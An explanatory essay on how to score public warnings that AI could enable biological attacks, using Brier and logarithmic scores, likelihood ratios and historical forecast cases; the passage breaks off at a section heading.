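# How to score biosecurity warnings about AI when no attack has occurred

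## What is a biosecurity warning, and what does scoring it mean?

A biosecurity warning about artificial intelligence is a public statement that AI may help someone do harm with a disease or a toxin, usually with advice on how to prevent it. Such warnings became common in 2023. They concern two kinds of software. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can combine scattered scientific information into one answer and help a user work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict the structure of proteins or help design new ones, and they are hard to use without training. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, expects AI agents to run these specialised tools for users within a few years, so the distinction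 between the two kinds may not last.

Scoring a warning means comparing it with what happened, using a rule chosen beforehand, and writing down the result. Meteorologists routinely score rain forecasts this way, but security advisers mostly don't score their warnings. In this field they have an unusually good reason, which is that the event most of the warnings are about has not occurred.

### Who warns, and who disagrees

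The early warnings reached governments within months. In spring 2023, OpenAI published a safety document for its model GPT-4, judging that the model's information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. A few weeks later, the journal *Science* reported on an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which undergraduates questioned chatbots about pandemic agents. By November, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had taken up the concern before a summit on AI safety, and the Biden administration had issued an executive order that included a plan to study it. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), who trace these events in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, think the concern spread in large part because of hype.

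That year, Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes into an office building next to the West Wing to brief officials. He said that the tubes held the ingredients of a pandemic agent and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that the test tubes had a powerful effect on the officials. They were weaker as evidence, because Casagrande was a scientist and weapons inspector, and his getting information from a chatbot didn't show what a beginner could have done with the same answers.

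Warnings now come from academics, AI developers and governments. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that academics at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities wrote in *Science* in 2026 that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". The plainest recent government statement came from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who in October 2026 named biological weapons as the misuse of AI he would give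 the most weight.

The sceptics are also specialists. Lentzos and colleagues argue that much of what a chatbot can tell a would-be attacker is already on the internet, and that the skill needed to handle living material is a bigger obstacle than obtaining the material. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a US commission on biotechnology concluded that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* in September 2026 that today's chatbots had a fairly small net effect on biological risk. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence "limited and contested", which still seems a fair description of the whole argument.

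### Where things stand at the end of 2026

As of the end of November 2026, there is no publicly known large-scale attack that AI enabled.

McCallum's speech of 13 October is the best single support for that statement. He heads a service that sees secret intelligence, and LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him describing AI's effect on biological weapons as "Not yet realised". Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* makes the narrower claim that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. That claim would not cover a human attacker who used a chatbot. On 29 November, Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026) still treated weapons made with AI as a future possibility.

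The word "publicly" matters in the statement because reporting is patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assessed 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A large epidemic would be noticed, but investigators could easily miss evidence of AI use in the attacker's chat history. "Large-scale" matters because smaller incidents have occurred, including foiled plots and misuse that developers blocked.

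### Four claims in one warning

Consider an invented warning, close in tone to many real ones:

> Chatbots can now coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work, so many more people can make a biological weapon. One of them will carry out an attack with AI's help before the end of 2027. Governments should make every seller of synthetic DNA screen its orders.

The remark about coaching beginners is a claim about *capability*, meaning what AI systems can do or will be able to do. The statement that many more people could therefore cause harm is a claim about *risk*. Naming the end of 2027 makes a claim about *timing*, and the call for screening is *advice*. Any of these parts can be right while another is wrong, but readers tend to accept or reject them all at once.

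Even if the coaching works, the claim about risk may be false, because something other than knowledge may be holding people back. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the same outlet that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use a biological weapon.

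Now suppose the coaching fails: the chatbot gives beginners bad advice, and they get nowhere. The call for screening could still be sound, because a trained biologist who never opens a chatbot may also want to order DNA. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. (The reverse can happen too. The danger may be real while the screening rule burdens honest laboratories and stops nobody.)

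A warning can predict an event too early or too late. An attack in 2031 would confirm most of the invented warning but not its date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later testing found that it already had. An attack could also happen when predicted even though the attacker's chatbot contributed nothing useful, in which case the date would look right but the reasoning behind it would be wrong.

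Separating the parts of a warning removes some of the apparent disagreement. Endy doubts that chatbots have changed the present risk much, but he thinks this could change as models designed for biology improve. Anthropic, which issues some of the loudest warnings, disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases of possible weapons-related use, but said these were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Both make separate claims about today's risk and later capability, and each claim needs its own score.

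Surveys also often combine claims about present risk with forecasts. Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 100 national security experts about AI and biological weapons, and 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk or will do so within two to three years. That 70% would include both someone who thinks AI has already raised the risk and someone who expects it to do so in 2028. If AI had not meaningfully increased the risk by 2027, the first person would be wrong, but it would be too early to judge the second.

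### Uplift, base rates and resolvable questions

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with "internet-only resources", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. In a hypothetical example, if 10 in 100 beginners finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine and 15 in 100 finish it with a chatbot, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a 50% increase. Uplift depends on the comparison group, so even a chatbot that answers nearly every biology question correctly gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same answers without it.

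Any measured uplift is specific to the people and task tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate about whether harmful capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable novices. It also notes that evaluations usually test single tools, whereas a real project might combine several, so the results could overstate or understate uplift. Uplift on one exercise is some evidence about capability, but much weaker evidence about the chance of an attack.

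A *base rate* is how often a given kind of event happens in a given period. For biological attacks it is low. Batalis put the total at "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history", compared with a huge sample of cyberattacks. The figure depends heavily on which events count. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. There are a handful of attacks of that size, but none that killed millions, the kind Amodei writes about, so forecasters must estimate the probability of such an attack without a historical count.

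A *resolvable question* has a date, a threshold and a named source that will settle it. The invented warning has a date but no threshold or named source. A usable version might be: "By 31 December 2027, will the government of any country publicly find that an attacker killed at least 100 people there with a biological agent, and used an AI system to prepare?" People can object to the figure of 100 or to trusting governments now, before anyone knows which side those choices will favour.

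### Two ways to keep score

Once a question is resolvable and a forecaster has attached a probability to it, arithmetic can do the rest. The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if there is no attack and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if there is one. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event scores 0.25 each time.

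The *logarithmic score* looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and takes its natural logarithm with the sign reversed:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are again better. The same 10% forecast scores −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.11 if there is no attack and −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30 if there is one.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and announces p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. An adviser who believes 5% but announces 30% to get attention should therefore expect a score 0.0625 worse than if she had announced 5%.

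The Brier and logarithmic rules treat small probabilities very differently, which matters because this field deals mainly with them. A sceptic who believes an attack has a 5% chance but announces zero worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0025. Under the logarithmic rule, the same sceptic faces an infinite penalty if the attack happens. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% for an attack that then happens receive nearly equal Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998) but quite different logarithmic scores (4.6 and 6.9). Whoever runs the scoring should decide before the results come in whether the 1% forecast should count as much better in such a case.

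These formulas work well for claims about capability and timing, which eventually prove true or false. They work less well for claims about risk, because a risk can rise a lot without any visible effect. Advice is even harder to score, because its value depends on what would have happened if nobody had followed it, and if it prevents an attack, there is no attack to show that it was needed.

### Why keep score at all

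Governments and AI developers already commit money and make rules based on these claims. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The American government has imposed rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a November 2026 round-up by Homeland Security Newswire. Developers have added safeguards to their most capable models despite incomplete evidence about real-world risk, a step that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls precautionary. Anthropic's latest models restrict some questions about biological research, which can also affect scientists with legitimate purposes.

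That spending may be wise, but a minister deciding whether to renew it would want to know which advisers have been right before, and there is currently very little record of this. Without scores, the minister can't judge advisers on their past performance and has to rely on their reputation and eloquence.

Claims that the danger is overblown are also forecasts that assign a low probability, and they need a date and a threshold as much as warnings do. Lentzos and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that AI as it then stood was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons "in the next few years". That is more specific than most dismissals, and so far nothing publicly known contradicts it. But "unlikely" could mean 40% or 2%, which would score 0.16 and 0.0004 if no increase comes, and "the next few years" has no end date.

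When no attack occurs, sceptics also score better than people who gave warnings, even if the warnings stated the right probability. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers to rate AI risks. The group gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm, a category wider than biology, would lead to catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, as Alsumaria's *Experts at a Loss over a Deadly Disease Designed by AI* reports. If 2030 passes without one, the researchers will score 0.0144, and a sceptic who said 1% would beat them with a lower score of 0.0001. Yet even if 12% was exactly right, the sceptic would win 88 times in 100. A single question, however carefully worded, is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, and a fair comparison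 needs many questions that both have forecast.

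## How much does a year without an attack tell us?

A year without an attack counts against the warnings, because such a year is more likely if the risk is low than if it is high. The difference is tiny for the estimates careful forecasters tend to give. It becomes substantial only when someone has put a high probability on an attack by a near date.

### Two views of one quiet year

Suppose one person puts the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and another puts it at 1.5%. Both figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert in that study gave 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

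If the risk is 0.3%, the chance of a quiet year is 99.7%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 98.5%. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a quiet year favours the lower figure:

0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012

A reader who found the two figures equally plausible on 1 January should put 50.3% on the lower one by 31 December. As long as the risk stays constant, the ratios for successive years multiply, so the number of quiet years needed for odds of 3 to 1 (which would bring the same reader to 75%) is

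n = ln 3 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 91

A 91-year period starting in 2026 would run to the end of 2116. Even if it passed without an epidemic of this kind, the matter would be far from settled, because with a true risk of 1.5% a year there would still be about a one in four chance of that happening.

An epidemic is five times as likely in any given year on the higher view as on the lower one, so a single epidemic would offset the evidence from about 133 quiet years.

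The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise any human-caused epidemic as human-caused. If they would recognise only half, the yearly chance of a recognised epidemic is 0.15% under one view and 0.75% under the other, and reaching odds of 3 to 1 would take about 182 years without a recognised epidemic.

### What a run of quiet years rules out

It is also possible to ask which annual risks a run of n quiet years excludes, without comparing two particular views. The usual convention is to exclude any risk so high that the run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline risk p then satisfies

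(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n years with no events, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is about 3/n. Excluding an annual risk of 1.5% takes about 200 years without an attack, and excluding 0.3% takes about 1,000.

The actual record is much shorter. On Transformer's account, the United States has gone about 25 years without a biological attack deadlier than the anthrax letters, so the upper bound on the annual risk of one there is about 11%. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four of those years, and four quiet years exclude only annual risks above 53%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 75% here, because it works badly for short runs.)

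This doesn't mean the risk is probably close to the upper bound of 11%. Someone may have good reasons to think it is far lower, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the years without an attack.

### What the scores look like

The Brier and logarithmic scores for a single year lead to the same conclusion.

| Stated annual risk | Brier, no epidemic | Brier, epidemic | Logarithmic, no epidemic | Logarithmic, epidemic |
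|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 | 0.003 | 5.81 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 | 0.015 | 4.20 |

After a year without an attack, both forecasters have almost perfect scores. The one who said 0.3% leads by about 0.0002 on the Brier score and 0.012 on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic lead is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.012, so adding logarithmic scores across years is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. The Brier lead grows so slowly that one epidemic would erase 110 years of it.

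Researchers who build numerical models of biological risk also lack outcomes to check their numbers against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that in computer security, counts of real breaches can correct a wrong estimate, whereas a biological model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist". For global catastrophes, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* relies on expert surveys, earlier risk assessments and deliberately simple models, and says the results should be treated as rough guesses.

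### High probabilities with near dates

Suppose someone says that an attack is "more likely than not within five years". That means a probability above 50%, so scoring it as exactly 50% is generous. If five years pass without an attack, this forecast gave that outcome a 50% chance, while the 0.3% view gave it 0.997⁵, or 98.5%. The ratio is 1.97, so the evidence favors the 0.3% view by about 2 to 1. It would take 56 years without an attack to favor an annual probability of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by as much.

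An even chance of an attack over five years implies an annual risk of about 13%. If a warning put the chance at 90% within five years, five years without an attack would count against it by nearly 10 to 1. The previous section's invented warning, that someone "will" carry out an attack before the end of 2027, would do worse. If "will" means 95%, reaching the end of 2027 without an attack would count against that warning by about 20 to 1.

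These ratios hold only if both sides are talking about the same event. A person can believe, without contradiction, that an epidemic with 100,000 deaths has a 0.3% annual chance and that someone will probably mail a poisoned letter. Two forecasts made before chatbots were widely used show how much this matters.

#### "World at Risk"

In December 2008 the WMD Commission, which the US Congress had created, published *World at Risk*, a report on nuclear and biological terrorism. Its executive summary opened with a forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The forecast was conditional. *The Clock Is Ticking*, a later progress report by the commission, quotes the condition as "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* quoted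 the forecast without the condition.

By the end of 2013, there had been no nuclear terrorism and no biological attack that killed large numbers of people. If the commission meant attacks of this kind, and we ignore the condition it attached to its forecast, its Brier score is 0.25 at best. A forecaster who had given such an attack a 0.3% chance each year would have scored 0.0002.

But it isn't clear that the commission meant that. Henry Sokolski, one of its nine members, told the Arms Control Association that the forecast depended on a government estimate in which the attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". On that reading, someone would have to check five years of small incidents before marking the forecast wrong. Bob Graham, the former senator who chaired the commission, pointed out that the anthrax letters killed five people but cost billions of dollars,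 so he seems to have had attacks of that size in mind as well.

Later statements did not define the forecast event precisely either. In its January 2010 report, the WMD Commission said the weapon was more likely to be biological. The Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* framed the question as the chance of a successful nuclear or biological attack, although the original sentence referred to weapons of mass destruction, a term that usually covers chemical weapons too. The reasoning behind the forecast is also hard to check, because *World at Risk* arguably did not substantiate it, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*.

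The critics deserve less credit than the lack of an attack in 2013 might suggest. Jane Harman, who then chaired a congressional subcommittee on terrorism risk, said that it was "time to retire the fear card". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued more persuasively that groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make biological weapons and failed. That argument looks sound in hindsight, but neither it nor Harman's remark included a probability, so there is no number to compare with the commission's 0.25.

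#### The 2015 survey

The other case has a threshold of at least 100 people affected. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), published in *Science*, reports a survey of 59 people who knew the subject, including current and former US officials, academics and people in industry. They estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack affecting at least that many people within ten years. They answered anonymously, read one another's answers and could then revise their own. The answers ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%, according to an Ars Technica article that a blog reposted as *Risk* (2015).

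The ten years ended in August 2025 with no publicly known attack that clearly met the threshold. If that counts as no attack, the average forecast has a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The 0.3% view gave this outcome about 2.3 times the probability that the average forecast did. The participants' individual scores must average worse than 0.33, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest errors. Anyone who said 100% would score 1 under the Brier rule and infinity under the logarithmic rule.

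The word "affecting" is somewhat ambiguous. If it includes people who took precautionary antibiotics, a fairly small incident could reach 100. But this gap is much smaller than the one in *World at Risk*, and a scorer could close it with one more sentence.

A decade without an attack favours a participant who gave one a 1% chance over a participant who said 90% by about 10 to 1, but over one who said 5% by only 1.04 to 1. Most of today's serious disagreement about AI and biological weapons is like that between 1% and 5%, so such a decade does little to settle it.

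Two missed forecasts are too few to show that experts on biological weapons exaggerate. When an expert correctly puts the chance of an attack at 50%, there will still be no attack half the time. Showing a habit of exaggeration would take a longer list of such forecasts, including the forgotten ones. That list might include the 2005 Lugar survey. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites it for an expert estimate of a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. But even a small chemical attack would have made that forecast come true, so it is little evidence of whether experts exaggerate the biological risk.

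### Finley's tornadoes

People who have no patience for squared errors may prefer to count how often a forecaster was right. Meteorologists found out what is wrong with this in 1884. That spring J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, stating each time whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the results:

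| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Yet Finley clearly had some skill, even though nearly three in four of his warnings were false alarms. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears, which made one about 33 times as likely after a warning as after an all-clear. Percentage correct doesn't reflect this skill because the 2,680 easy cases make up most of the total.

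Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the hits a forecaster would get by luck. With 100 warnings and 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, luck alone would give about 1.8 hits. Gilbert took the hits beyond that number and divided them by all the cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, again after removing the lucky hits:

(28 − 1.8) / (100 + 51 − 28 − 1.8) ≈ 0.216

The philosopher C. S. Peirce had a simpler idea. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he had raised a false alarm:

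28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.523

Both measures give zero to the person who never forecasts a tornado.

The biosecurity counterpart of that person is a commentator who predicts every January that there will be no large AI-enabled attack that year. So far the commentator has been right every time, without needing to know anything about biology or AI. Percentage correct also can't distinguish the 0.3% view from the 1.5% view, since both count as predictions of "no attack".

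The measures that Peirce and Gilbert proposed in 1884 for scoring tornado forecasts don't help yet, because they need some of the forecast events to have occurred. With no attacks on record, Peirce's measure requires dividing by zero, and Gilbert's gives a score of zero to everyone who has forecast an attack, however good their reasons. The measures could be applied to smaller, more common events, provided that those events are informative about large ones.

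### Scoring only the disasters

If quiet years carry so little information, one alternative is to wait for a disaster and then check who predicted it. The public already judges forecasters in roughly this way. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight.

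*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the problem in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcome, so the extremist's forecasts are far too high nearly every time.

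Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster had an average squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the highest outcomes, about 5% of the total, the ideal forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. The extremist did better on these cases, despite having no extra knowledge, because the selection had removed the cases in which exaggeration increases the error. They write that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" when forecasts are evaluated only after a catastrophe.

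The same thing happens with attack forecasts. Someone who believes the risk is 1.5% and reports that number gets a Brier score of 0.97 if an attack happens. If they had reported 100%, they would have scored a perfect 0. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but only if years without an attack are scored too, when the 100% forecast gets 1, the worst possible score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters otherwise have an incentive to exaggerate, because nobody checks the forecast if the event doesn't happen, and they benefit greatly if it does.

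Scoring only the years without an attack would be just as bad in the other direction, because forecasters would score best by announcing a probability of zero. No year so far has had an attack, but that is different from a rule that excludes years with one. If the scorer commits now to counting every year, forecasters keep their incentive to be honest even if an attack never comes.

Selecting cases by what forecasters said is safe, and Lerch and colleagues recommend it over selecting by what happened. For instance, one could collect every published claim that put the probability of a biological attack above 50% and check how many came true. The collection would include *World at Risk* and the higher answers in the 2015 survey, along with any similar claims that turned out to be right. For forecasts that cover a range of outcomes, such as the number of deaths, Lerch and colleagues also describe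 weighted scoring rules that give more weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration.

### When the risk is changing

The calculations so far treat the risk as constant. Most warnings about AI claim that the risk is rising, so earlier years without an attack are almost no help in testing them. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% because AI matched the virologists in April 2025 may agree with everybody else that it was 0.3% before then. Both sides would then make the same prediction for 2001 or 2015, so those years are not evidence for either. Their predictions differ only from April 2025 onward, and by the end of November 2026 the absence of an attack since then favoured the lower figure by about 1.02 to 1.

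A gradual rise is even harder to test. Suppose one forecaster expects a constant annual risk of 0.3%, while another expects the risk to rise by 0.3 percentage points a year, from 0.3% in 2026 to 1.5% in 2030. If 2026 and 2027 both pass without an attack, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 1.003 to 1. After five years without an attack, the ratio is still only 1.03 to 1.

Estimates from history have the same weakness. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used a database of past attacks to estimate how likely each type of weapon was to produce an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. For chemical and biological weapons, the estimate was 2.3%, with a range from 0 to 8.5%. These estimates apply to the future only if the rate of attacks and the mix of weapons stay similar, and the study urges "strong caution" about assuming that.

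Righetti tried to estimate the change directly. He put the annual chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic at 0.15% today, and at 1.0% if AI could both coach more science graduates through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. It would take about 129 quiet years, all after AI had reached that level, for the evidence to favor the lower figure over the higher one by 3 to 1. His range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. About 22 quiet years would rule out 13%, but the bottom of the range equals his central estimate for the risk without such AI, so no number of quiet years could distinguish the two.

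A forecaster who expects the risk to rise can make the claim easier to score by publishing a separate probability for each year. If no attack occurred in 2027, that would count against the 2027 figure, and the 2030 figure would be scored when that year ended.

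## How can vague and conditional warnings be made scorable?

Few people who warn about AI and biological weapons publish a probability for each year. They write that an attack could happen, is likely, or will come unless governments act. To score such a warning, someone has to turn it into a probability and a date, and their choices can determine who looks right.

### What "could" and "likely" commit an author to

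In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that the abilities behind AI's progress in biology "could also potentially be misused to help people with minimal expertise" recreate biological threats (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). Misuse would confirm this warning, but no later event can contradict it, because even if nobody ever misuses a model, somebody could have. Claims that use "may" or "might" are equally hard to contradict. Sceptics make them too, as when Lentzos and colleagues allow that AI "might help someone looking for information".

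A scorer should first settle which sense of "could" a warning uses, because the word sometimes describes an ability that can be tested. For example, anyone with a laboratory can check the claim "This model could coach a beginner through a laboratory exercise" by having beginners try the exercise with the model's help. The same test can't check the claim "A terrorist could use this model."

"Likely" rules out some probabilities, but readers disagree about which ones. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, cite earlier research in which people's readings of the word ranged from 30% to 80%. If the event happens, a reading of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a reading of 80% gets 0.04. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.09 and 0.64.

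Governments have acted on misreadings of this kind. In 1961, American military planners gave an invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of succeeding, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took that as encouragement. The general who wrote the assessment later said he had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

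### Turning words into numbers

Lehner and colleagues developed a procedure for scoring documents that contain no probabilities, and tried it on 14 of them. Nine were forecasts by Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and three came from the defence publisher Jane's. The other two were US National Intelligence Estimates, one on Iraq and one on terrorism.

The researchers began by extracting every claim about a future event, keeping close to the original wording even when it was very vague. Readers with professional experience in intelligence, policy or law then estimated the probability each author had meant, regardless of their own views. The researchers supplied a deadline where the author had given none. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, checked whether each event had happened. The researchers then averaged the readers' probabilities and compared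 them with the outcomes, as they would for numerical forecasts.

Three claims from the 2007 estimate on Iraq show how this went:

| Claim about 2007 to mid-2009 | Readers' probabilities | Did it happen? (two raters) | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria will provide a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | Yes, yes | Happened |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 0.80, 0.85, no answer | No, don't know | Did not happen |
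| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | Yes, no | Unresolved |

The American analysts wrote that Turkey was "determined to" eliminate the safe haven. One reader took this as a fairly confident forecast that Turkey would do it, and another as a description of what Turkey wanted.

Such splits were less common than one might expect. Lehner and colleagues extracted 237 events, and the three readers who covered every document all gave a probability for 201 of these events. The intraclass correlation between their answers was 0.70, where 1 means the answers were always identical and a value near 0 means they were unrelated. Some readers consistently gave higher probabilities than others, with averages between 62% and 71%. When two raters both gave a verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. There was a usable outcome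 for 187 events, 115 of which had happened.

The forecasts were fairly well *calibrated*, meaning that events happened about as often as predicted. Of the 51 events that readers rated about 90% likely, 41 happened. Across all probabilities, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was 11 percentage points.

By another measure they looked poor. The average distance between probability and outcome was 0.36, when saying 50% every time would have earned 0.50. Lehner and colleagues blame the choice of subject for most of this. Authors with little space write about uncertain events and leave out the obvious ones, so 61% of the forecasts fell between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated author who publishes only 75% forecasts should expect a Brier score of about 0.19, while one who sticks to 95% forecasts should expect 0.05. For the same reason, comparing the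 raw scores of two biosecurity authors is meaningless unless both have forecast the same events. (The average distance is also not a proper scoring rule, as Lehner and colleagues more or less concede. Someone who believes 70% gets a better expected result from it by announcing 100%.)

Ideally, the readers who assign probabilities would not know what happened. In this study, they read 11 of the 14 documents after the forecast period had ended, so they could have known the outcomes. The three they read near the start of the period were about as well calibrated as the rest, which is reassuring, but three is a small sample and the documents were different. The problem is worse for old biosecurity warnings. Readers know that no large AI-enabled attack has occurred, and may unconsciously decide that an author who wrote "a serious possibility" in 2023 meant 10% rather than 40%. That would make the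 warnings look more accurate than they were. If a warning's deadline has not passed, the scorer can avoid this problem by having readers assign probabilities now.

### When the analysts write down the numbers

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) used numbers from the forecasters themselves, which are better than readers' guesses. From 2005 to 2011, analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government intelligence unit attached a numerical probability to each forecast as they drafted their reports. For instance, "very unlikely" might carry a 1 out of 10, and "almost certain" a 9. The numbers appeared only in the internal versions, and officials elsewhere in government received just the words.

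The 15 analysts made 3,881 judgments in that time, and Mandel and Barnes could score 1,514 of them. A quarter of the judgments explained events instead of forecasting them, and another 15% were conditional. Of the 2,315 that remained, 372 had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which they and their managers thought too imprecise to translate into numbers. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts described the event too loosely for anyone to say whether it had happened. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 more for technical reasons.

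The analysts did very well on the remaining forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events occurred. Two outside experts judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, and Mandel and Barnes got the best calibration by raising forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 90% to certainty.

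They also put the "could" and "might" forecasts back in, treating each as 50%, and the average score rose only to 0.097. Using 50% is a reasonable stress test for Canadian political forecasts, because about half of the events happened. But it makes no sense for a warning that someone "could" start a pandemic, since hardly anyone who writes that means a one in two chance. A scorer should mark such sentences as unscorable and publish the count, so that readers can see how much of an author's output is too vague to test.

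Verbal forecasts can be informative when their wording is definite enough. In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found them well calibrated but too cautious.

### "I never said 80%"

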